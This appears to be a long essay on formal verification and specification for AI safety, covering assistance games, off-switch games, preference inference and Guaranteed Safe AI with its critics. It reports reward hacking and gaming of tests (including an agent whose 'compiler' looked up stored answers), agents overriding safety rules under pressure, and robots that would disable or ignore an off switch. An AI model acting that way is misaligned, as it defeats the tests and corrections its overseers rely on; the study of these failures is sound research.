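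If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is about 11.3 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. The same runs therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on what counts as completing a task. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

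Other measurements suggest that such behaviour is less common. *OWE-Bench* (2026) found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 percent) across fourteen models, and no attempt to tamper with the scoring raised a score. The model with the highest rate, 5.3 percent, was in the middle of the ranking, so the behaviour isn't limited to weak models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates depend heavily on the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that more models tend to make attempts on harder tasks, and *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more exploitation on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. The *EvilGenie* result fits the theory well, because an ambiguous problem leaves more choices to the model. *EvilGenie* also reports a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but can't rule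 out that the behaviour has only moved to harder tasks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones. The gap reached 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but some of it may be ordinary failure to make features work together. In one case that was almost certainly reward hacking, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

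### Constraints that can be fully met

A defender of formal specifications can reply that a specification is pass-or-fail, not a score, so a program that satisfies it has nothing left to gain. Suppose engineers require only that a be at least 60. The system can go from (30, 30) to (60, 30), worth 13.22, and stop. The requirement gives it no reason to change b. This answers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which assumes a reward that the system keeps increasing.

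But (60, 0) also satisfies the requirement, and it is worth only 7.75. The outcome depends on how the system chooses between states that pass. If it changes as little as possible, people do well. If it chooses the state that takes the fewest resources, and maintaining b takes some, they don't. Tan's model shows this problem in practice. "At least 0" is a bounded requirement that a program can fully meet, and the model met it in the way that took the least effort. A bounded specification removes the incentive to overshoot, but not the incentive to satisfy it without doing the intended work.

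A bounded target can also become open-ended if the system tries to maximise its chance of meeting it. If the system can't measure *a* exactly, it may raise *a* to 70 or 90 to be more certain of meeting the target, and take the difference from *b*.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents that aim for a target range instead of a maximum, and then use further safety criteria to choose how to reach it. Because the range applies to the average result, a system with a target of 55 to 65 could toss a coin between 20 and 100 and still hit it, so the further criteria have to exclude such gambles. Skalse and colleagues mention another alternative, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of a set of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This makes extreme results unlikely if few of the actions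 lead to them.

The reply is weakest when a system has constraints and also an open-ended goal, as most useful agents do. In the example with three quantities, the constraint on b made the system take everything from c. The system may also break constraints that are only instructions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents may put the task ahead of their safety rules when the two conflict, and proposes separating an agent's reasoning from the execution of its actions. A verified runtime monitor is more reliable than instructions because it can block any action that would take b below 20, whatever the agent is trying to do, but it doesn't protect c until somebody adds c to the specification.

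## Specifying how to find out what people want

Once somebody notices that c is missing, engineers can add it to the specification by hand. They could instead specify a procedure by which the system finds out what people care about, without listing the values themselves. A verifier could then check a fixed property, namely that the system follows the procedure. Whether the procedure finds the right values depends on assumptions about people that the proof takes as given.

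### Assistance games

The best-developed procedure of this kind is a game between a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ stands for what the human wants
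- P₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less

Both players know P₀, but only the human knows θ. Both receive the same reward at every step. The robot's goal is therefore to earn reward for the human, and only its information about θ changes. For example, if it learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it makes them coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself. Later papers call these games assistance games.

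In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, a robot that infers θ is close to 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because the human and robot share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot about θ and the robot learns from it.

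The robot also needs to know whether the human is teaching. Two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.5 if the human is ignoring the robot, but above about 0.55 if the human is teaching and would have made one of each for values of θ near the middle. More generally, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that wrongly expects teaching does worse than one that wrongly expects none.

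Engineers could prove that a robot's policy earns the highest possible expected reward in such a game. The proof would hold for a given P₀ and a given model of how the human's actions depend on θ.

### A robot that asks before it acts

Assistance games interest safety researchers mainly because they can give a robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

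Suppose an AI assistant is considering whether to delete a folder of old files. Deleting it is worth 10 if the owner doesn't need the files and −10 if they do, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they don't. If the owner always answers correctly, the options are worth:

- Delete at once: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Ask: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6

Asking is best because the human can refuse an action that would turn out badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, asking is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, and no better when the robot is certain which.

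The owner may also answer wrongly. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the assistant asks only if e is below 0.4. More generally, when a good and a bad result matter equally, an assistant that leans towards deleting asks only if the owner's chance of answering wrongly is lower than the chance that deleting is a mistake. If the assistant is 99 percent confident that deleting is right, it won't ask an owner who is wrong 2 percent of the time. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

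But a wrong model of the human can also stop the assistant from asking. Suppose the owner is wrong 5 percent of the time, while the error rate in the assistant's model is 50 percent, perhaps because engineers fitted it to strangers answering unfamiliar questions. Asking is worth 5.5, but the assistant calculates that it is worth 1 and deletes the folder without asking. A proof that the assistant maximises expected reward according to its model would still be valid.

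Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but that one with too little confidence is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Engineers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The researchers also point out a limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, use those sources, and then decide for itself.

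### Errors that learning doesn't correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error in the reward function. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it chooses that action regardless of what the human advises or what it learns about θ.

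Suppose an off switch becomes available after the robot has started on the risky action. The faulty robot has no reason to obey it, since under its formula shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and the loss of 50 in each lowers the average by 2.5. The robot never gets more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. The theorem about deference doesn't apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Here they can't become correct, since neither value of θ makes the faulty formula give −50.

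Carey gets a better result by programming the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. Engineers then need to trust one small module instead of a whole model of human values. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, the problem returns. Rewarding shutdown doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, a robot without the error shuts down too and achieves nothing. If the reward only makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down, the robot will avoid the switch even when that route offers only a tiny benefit.

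Deference can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation. Suppose an assistant is considering deleting old files, and there is a 25 percent chance that they have a backup. Only the assistant can see whether they do, and only the owner knows whether they need the files. Deleting is worth −10 if the owner needs the files and there is no backup, and 10 otherwise. If the assistant always asks, an owner who needs the files will refuse, because they expect deletion to be worth 0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · (−10) = −5. Always asking gives an average of 6, while asking only when there is no backup, and otherwise deleting without asking, gives 7. Telling the owner about the backup would work just as well, if the assistant can do so and the owner believes it.

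*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee that such a system stops whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The system must be able to control its own shutdown and must have all the information that the human's request depends on. The human must never request a shutdown when continuing would be better. Engineers can compare these conditions with an actual system and its users, but few users will satisfy the last one.

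Newer results also rest on assumptions about people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures rewards from 0 to 1 and averages them over goals drawn from a fixed distribution. By that measure, an assistant that serves 99 percent of people perfectly and does nothing for the rest scores 0.99. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts by modeling a person's choices as the result of a single utility function plus random errors, and both players know how large those errors tend to be. Spizzirri objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. For someone who can't rank two careers, every available θ may be wrong, which would put the robot in the same position as Carey's faulty one.

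### What behaviour reveals about preferences

An AI system could perhaps avoid these errors by learning the model of the human from behaviour as well. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method on which assistance games build, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that they act optimally or nearly so. Even with that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to each leaves the same actions optimal. More observation can resolve other ambiguities. For example, somebody who always takes the left-hand road may like that road or dislike the right-hand one, and an observer can find out which by seeing what they choose when there is a third road.

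Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that observation can't remove. They call the process that turns a person's reward function R into behaviour a planner, p. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, which says what they would do in every situation, then

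p(R) = π

The AI system has to find both the planner p and the reward function R, but it observes only the policy π. Any reward function is compatible with π, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π.

Suppose somebody keeps losing at chess. The natural explanation is that they want to win and overlook threats. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows at least three others:

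- The player wants nothing and moves out of habit. (R is 0 everywhere, and p always outputs π.)
- The player wants to make exactly these moves and plans perfectly. (R is 1 for each move they make and 0 for every other move.)
- The player hates every move they make and always picks the worst one. (R is −1 for each move they make and 0 for every other move, and p picks the lowest reward.)

All of these predict the same moves in every possible position, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If an AI system has no information about which reward function is right, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss.

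Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Computing π from p and R takes only one short extra step, so no explanation can be much shorter than π. The three strange explanations need only π and a few more lines, which puts them among the simplest. Flipping the signs in the natural explanation also adds very little length, and it describes a player who wants to lose but plans backwards and so tries, badly, to win.

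Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to include the exact size of each bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the natural explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is reasonable.

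They conclude that an AI system needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about people's rewards or planning that nobody can derive from observations alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, would exclude the player who wants to lose. But it wouldn't settle whether a reckless move was a blunder or reflected a taste for risk, which an assistant would need to know before offering a warning.

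Engineers could prove that a learning algorithm finds the reward function that best explains somebody's behaviour for a given planner. The planner determines what counts as a mistake, and people would have to agree on which planner to use.

### The output of an idealised deliberation

Indirect normativity relies less on how people behave now. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act on the wishes they would then share. This requirement is stated in ordinary language, so a verifier can't check a program against it as written.

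Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea precise by defining the target as the output of an idealised deliberation. In general, a definition of this kind has the form

U = D(h)

where h is a mathematical description of a person, D describes the conditions under which they deliberate, and U is the utility function that they finally choose. Once somebody has fixed h and D, U is a definite mathematical object, even if nobody can ever compute it. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is definite in the same way. An AI system could estimate U and act on its estimate, and engineers could try to prove that it does so. Christiano doesn't consider the proposal an adequate solution. He claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

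A proof about U can't show that h describes the actual person, because that is a claim about the world, like the claim that everyone who waits at the traffic light sets off the detector. The proof also can't show that D leads to good judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. D therefore has to fix the order in which the person encounters the arguments, and different orders might produce different utility functions.

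U is also harder to validate than an ordinary specification. People can recognise a badly sorted list, but U should reflect what somebody would want after learning things they don't know today. If U recommended something that people now find repugnant, they would have no reliable way to tell whether this was a moral insight or a fault in D.

### Behaviour during the learning period

Even with a perfect h and D, a system has to act before it knows much about U. If it can learn only by observing people, its fastest method might be to keep them all in simulated worlds and run one scenario after another. More plausibly, it might take over their social-media feeds, provoke strong emotions and record the reactions. People might eventually get a future they like, but only after a long period of manipulation. Telling the system to avoid wrongful experiments wouldn't solve this, because it would have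 to identify them using values it is still learning.

Assistance games partly answer this objection. The shared reward counts from the first step, so harm done while learning lowers the robot's score. At first, though, the robot's estimate of that harm comes from P₀, which engineers have to write. Small benefits over a long future can also outweigh a large harm. If the robot doesn't discount later rewards, an experiment that does 1,000 units of harm and makes every later day better by 1 unit produces a net benefit in under three years. Engineers could restrict the robot to learning from existing books and records until it knows more. That rule is much easier to specify than human values, but the robot would learn more slowly.

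### A specification that doesn't mention humans

An AI system's model of people could stay outside the trusted base, as CompCert's intermediate languages do, if engineers proved a top-level property that doesn't mention people. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an article on the blog Structure and Guarantees, suggests that this lesson from verified software may apply to self-improving AI systems, but adds that the top-level specification will still be hard to get right.

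*An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment*, from the same blog, proposes a rule for the top level. The AI system would look for units that carry out well-integrated, internally aligned computation above a certain scale, and count the largest such units in any neighbourhood as the individuals that matter. This would exclude single cells, which are too small; half a brain, which is part of a larger unit; and a corporation, which is too loosely integrated because its employees have their own aims.

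The article justifies the scale by considering who could be asking the question. A society that is working out how to align AI must have enough computing power to do so, but it can't yet have set off a runaway improvement in AI. Evolution is slow, so the society's members are probably the simplest individuals that can do this work together. Human beings fit this description, and aliens might too.

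The article acknowledges that the rule might miss children and include supercomputers, and the second problem is serious. The article estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and the Frontier supercomputer about 10¹⁸, so any minimum that includes people also includes Frontier. Integration doesn't exclude it either, because according to the article, the machines in a data centre work together more closely than people do.

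The rule also doesn't specify what should happen to the individuals it finds. The article suggests that the AI system might leave them alone, and that engineers could measure interference by how much its actions disturb statistical patterns in those individuals. On this measure, life-saving surgery might count as a major interference, and secretly emptying the patient's bank account as a minor one.

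A third article, *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, argues that specifying the exact goal may matter less than people think. Even an AI system whose only goal is paperclips would have to defend them across a large region of space. Signals travel too slowly for one central brain to respond to every threat, so the system would create many separate intelligent individuals. The article still calls for an additional rule to protect human-like life. One reader comments that these individuals might live in constant torment or might not be moral patients at all, and the argument rules out neither possibility.

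Validating the proposed specification also requires referring to humans. The proposed test is whether the rule picks out people in the present world, and the proposed way to choose the minimum scale is to study what human societies needed to think about alignment.

### How far a model of the human can be tested

The proposals for systems that learn from people move much of the specification gap into a model of the human. Engineers can test part of this model. Carey describes policy-mixing, in which a robot follows the human's instructions for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts them.

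This check would work on the assistant that overestimated the owner's error rate. If the owner doesn't need 60 percent of their folders and answers wrongly 5 percent of the time, they approve 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 59 percent of deletions. The assistant's model, with an error rate of 50 percent, predicts 50 percent. The difference would probably be clear after a few hundred questions.

But 59 percent is also what a model predicts if the owner doesn't need 40 percent of the folders and answers wrongly 95 percent of the time, which gives 0.4 · 0.05 + 0.6 · 0.95. An assistant with this model would treat every "yes" as a probable "no" and delete the folders that the owner asked it to keep. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped sign. Predicting the owner's answers more accurately won't expose it, so somebody has to assume that people usually say yes to what they want.

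That assumption is far shorter than a list of human values, and almost everyone would accept it for folders, so learning from people shrinks the gap. It helps much less when people are easy to manipulate, disagree with one another, or have to judge effects they can't foresee, because then their approval is weaker evidence of what they want. No proof about the learning procedure can close the remaining gap.

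*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which summarises two papers from 2026, recommends a narrower target. It reports a proof that aligning AI systems with all human values is intractable, along with formal guarantees that a system will accept correction, even when it sees only part of its environment. It also gives limits on how often the system can fail to accept correction when it learns or plans imperfectly. Engineers could use such a guarantee without a complete model of what people want, although they would still have to specify what counts as a correction and who may give one.

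## Proving limited safety properties: Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

A guarantee that an AI system will accept correction covers one property and leaves most of what people want unstated. Some researchers hope that many such limited guarantees could together protect people from dangerous AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for this in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. They conclude that only proof can guarantee control over AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.

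In their plan, machines would not act without a proof. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks each action against a specification before allowing it. Processors would run only programs that come with proofs of safety, and drones and laboratory machines would need proofs too. A terrorist who used an AI system to plan an attack would have to get past a check at every stage. AI systems could write the programs and find the proofs, since a small trusted checker would catch any mistake. Society would agree on the safety standards, as it does for new medicines, and the hardware would enforce them.

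Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code satisfies the specification. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and in 2023 they considered only the code and the proof really hard. The specification now looks harder, since AI models can write many programs and prove them correct, while a person still has to judge the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is complex, and they suggest starting with easier ones.

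### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought this and several related proposals into one framework. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, as is Joseph Halpern, who helped to write the causal definition of harm.) A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three components besides the AI system itself:

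- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks the AI system, or each of its outputs, against the specification in the world model

Outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, so nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside.

Suppose an AI system controls the outlet of a reservoir, and the specification requires that the water never rise above 10 metres. Without a world model, engineers could prove things only about the system's commands, not about the water level. In the world model, rain and rivers might add between 0 and 0.3 metres an hour, and the outlet might take an hour to open, after which it drains water faster than it can arrive. If the AI system proposes to keep the outlet closed for another hour, the verifier approves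 if the water is at 9.4 metres or lower. The water will then be at 9.7 metres at most after that hour, and if the outlet starts to open then, the water will peak at 10 metres or below.

This world model is a sound over-approximation as long as the inflow stays within the range, even though it doesn't predict the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model lists a set of things people might do, and the verifier has to check every one. If the set is too wide, no controller passes, as with the car that brakes by itself.

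The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, and that people should ideally decide this together through deliberation.

### How confidence falls with time

A proof about the reservoir protects the valley only while the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps. Then the probability that it satisfies the specification in the real world is at least

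(1 − ε)ⁿ

Let a step be one hour, and suppose more than 0.3 metres of water arrives in an hour with probability 1 in 10,000. The rule then gives the following lower limits:

| Period | Steps (n) | (1 − ε)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 99.8% |
| 30 days | 720 | 93% |
| One year | 8,760 | 42% |

The true probabilities may be much higher, since an extreme storm does no damage to a half-empty reservoir. But to guarantee 99 percent for a whole year by this rule, engineers would need evidence for an ε of about 1 in 870,000.

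The rule also assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε at every step, given that the model has been right so far. This assumption is risky for a system that searches for good plans. Some plans look good and safe only because the model is wrong about them, and a thorough search will tend to find those. An error rate that engineers measured on ordinary plans is then too low for the plans the system chooses.

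Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions. If the two differ, a trustworthy backup takes over. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the period ends, which keeps n small.

None of this helps with a wrong specification, which the formula has no term for. If a campsite floods at 9 metres and nobody told the engineers, the campers can lose their tents even though every proof holds and the model is perfectly accurate.

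### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues list eight ways to obtain a safety specification, and rank them by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented". They don't classify them by whether they need a formal statement of values, but the descriptions make most of the answers clear:

| Level | Source of the specification | Does it need a formal statement of values? |
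|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | No |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system's safety | No, the judges use their own |
| 2 | A black-box AI system interprets a natural-language specification | No, ordinary language is enough |
| 3 | People write specifications for limited safety properties | No, only a formal statement of each property |
| 4 | People write the top level in logic, and neural networks represent some human concepts | In part, with the networks as proxies |
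| 5 | AI systems write the parts, and people audit all of them | Yes, for any part that concerns values |
| 6 | People write specifications for comprehensive safety properties | Yes, for whatever counts as safety |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything people might want, in all contexts | Yes, a complete one |

A complete encoding of human values tops this ranking only on the condition "if successfully implemented", which presupposes that somebody has already closed the specification gap. Limited properties rank lower, but people have written specifications for them and finished the proofs, as the builders of seL4 did.

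A Level 4 specification can use a neural network's judgments in place of a definition of values. It might require, for example, that the probability of a "harmed" state stay below one in a million, with the network deciding which states count as harmed. A verifier could in principle prove that a system meets this requirement, but the proof would show only that the network will rarely label a state as harmed. A powerful planner has a strong incentive to find states that the network mislabels.

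Level 5 depends on auditors judging specifications correctly, and people often misjudged even the short ones in the flag game. Auditing each part separately also doesn't show that the whole is right. For example, each rule for a trading system might be sensible, but there might be no rule for what happens when two of them apply at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss other routes, including assistance games and what they call conservative predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. One example is that the AI system has no incentive to influence anything outside its box. This avoids having to define harm but excludes most useful work. They also point out that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal account of what the system should optimise, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is fair, although a developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings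 usually doesn't claim to have a guarantee.

### From passwords to advice

As a rough test, a property doesn't need a statement of values if two people with opposite values would agree that a system had violated it. By this test, advocates' examples range from very easy to hopeless.

People can specify login protection without first agreeing on values. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. People with different values can agree that an intruder had no password, although their values affect who they think should get one. The property is also narrower than it sounds, because a computer that admits a thief with a stolen password still satisfies the specification. So does a lock with an easily guessed code, as long as it opens only for that code. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent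 an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples in hardware: AI chips that work only inside a certain area, stop working after a certain date, or have a remote off switch, and sensors that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them. These specifications refer to positions, times and signals. The proofs also need a world model, because a chip that gets its position from a radio signal is only as reliable as the signal. Engineers can verify that the off switch works without settling the political question of who should hold it.

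Secure messaging belongs in the same group. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind spent four weeks using AI agents to prove cryptographic guarantees for parts of the protocol behind the Signal app. The agents found no new faults in those parts. On older versions with known faults, they identified the faults and showed that the proof could not be completed. The work didn't cover the rest of the app or require anyone to decide which messages should be private.

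Driving needs more judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. A car might have to avoid people first, stay on its side of the line second and brake gently third, so it could cross the line to avoid a child. Few people would object to that order, but people might well disagree about whether the car should brake hard to avoid a dog if that risks injuring a passenger. The order can leave two rules unranked, so engineers don't have to settle every such case, but the car will still act one way or another when those rules conflict.

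The behavior of a whole self-driving car can be easier to specify than the behavior of its parts. Nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can specify that the car must keep its distance from pedestrians. Proving that it will do so requires a model of how often its vision system fails to detect one.

Other examples in the paper use words with much broader meanings. A household robot must ensure that "no harm comes to humans", and a system that stabilises the climate must not compromise the health of the ecosystem. The paper lists these requirements as specifications but states them in ordinary language. People have to define "harm" and "health" before anyone can prove that a system meets them, and the definition of harm by Halpern and his colleagues still requires somebody to choose a default.

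At the far end is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues see three obstacles:

- Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts all over the world. Aspirin is good advice for most headaches and dangerous advice for somebody with an allergy.
- Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model.
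- "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about the cases at the edge.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that she doesn't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because language is such an open domain that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". She thinks the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well and that don't depend heavily on what individual people do.

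This is a large concession, since people use AI systems mostly by talking to them. A commenter under her post asks what fraction of economically valuable work powerful AI could still do if developers used it only where they can verify the results. Much of the case for the framework depends on the answer, and nobody has a good estimate.

### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson, whose criticism Ammann quotes at length, argues that proofs concern symbols, not the world, and at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof about the landing itself, and none that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Brian Cantwell Smith made the same argument in 1985. Dickson adds that even a good model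 would need very detailed data about the initial state of the world.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the true value is 12 or 49, and engineers can often prove safety from the limit alone. They also need only a range for the starting state, not complete data. The reservoir's verifier needs an upper limit on the water level, 9.4 metres, but no data on individual raindrops.

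This is a good answer to the objection that models are imperfect, but someone has to supply a limit that is true and tight enough to be useful. Hydrologists have rainfall records to work from, but nobody has comparable limits for how people react to a persuasive message. The commenter who asked about economically valuable work also asks Ammann how one would even begin to over-approximate human psychology.

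Her post offers a partial answer, which is to restrict what the AI system can communicate. Suppose a verifier checks that a proposed solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI system can then either give that solution or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of its own choosing. If there were 1,024 acceptable solutions, its choice among them could carry 10 bits. The restriction therefore works for problems with few right answers, but not for tasks like writing a letter to a customer, where far too many answers are acceptable.

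Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if the most worrying AI scenarios are realistic, good enough world models must be possible. Those scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could hardly do if the world were too chaotic to predict. But the AI system's knowledge might be in a form that no person can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability.

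Dickson's other main objection is that the harms people worry about most are too complex to model or define. For example, he doesn't expect any chatbot to come with a proof that it will never misinform. Ammann answers that engineers can specify which states a particular system must not enter, and state its task separately, without specifying human preferences as a whole. For the reservoir, they would forbid water levels above 10 metres and might set the task of holding at least 6 metres at the start of summer, without having to put a value on a farm or a holiday.

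She also describes a design in which engineers prove only that the powerful controller keeps the system in states from which a simpler backup can return it to safety. Someone still has to define "safety" for the backup. The reservoir works this way, since its verifier checks only that opening the outlet can still prevent a flood, not whether the AI system manages water wisely.

Limits on states are much easier to write than preferences, and I think this is Ammann's strongest reply. But these limits protect only what somebody thought to list. If the AI system keeps the outlet shut through May to reach its target, the river below runs dry and the fish die. Engineers can add a minimum flow, and they can probably find most of the other missing limits by talking to farmers, anglers and the owner of the campsite, because a reservoir outlet can do only a limited number of things. An AI system with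 access to the internet can affect far more than anyone could list.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that by his account about a million developers use. He likes formal verification but objects to the claims people make for it. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) separates four things: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. There is a substantial gap between each and the next. He argues that a world model and a safety specification don't close the gaps. "You've just moved it around a bit", he says, because an engineer now has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather engineers spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

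Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions that may be false, and that hers makes them explicit so people can read and dispute them. By contrast, when a developer trains a chatbot on a written "constitution", it isn't clear how the text affects what the chatbot does. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this openness to help regulators, and to help governments that distrust one another check that each is keeping an agreement.

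Both are right that verification moves the problem from the system to its specification, and this is often the whole benefit. CompCert's users have to trust the definitions of two languages instead of a compiler, and the definitions are easier to inspect. Likewise, people can understand a login protection rule without reading the code that implements it. But a specification of "never harm anyone" is at least as hard to judge as the behaviour it is supposed to govern, so little is gained by moving the problem there.

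Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks with billions of parameters far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, and says that the guarantees concern outputs in a formal model, while the network remains a black box. Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes the plan to have AI produce only verified tools. He doubts that explicit software can match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. He also argues that once a tool can answer questions well, somebody will turn it into an agent by asking it for the best next action in a loop.

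In a blunter reply under Ammann's post, a commenter who is evidently Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole approach "vaporware". He complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary, though he admits that these are often different advocates. He also says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee.

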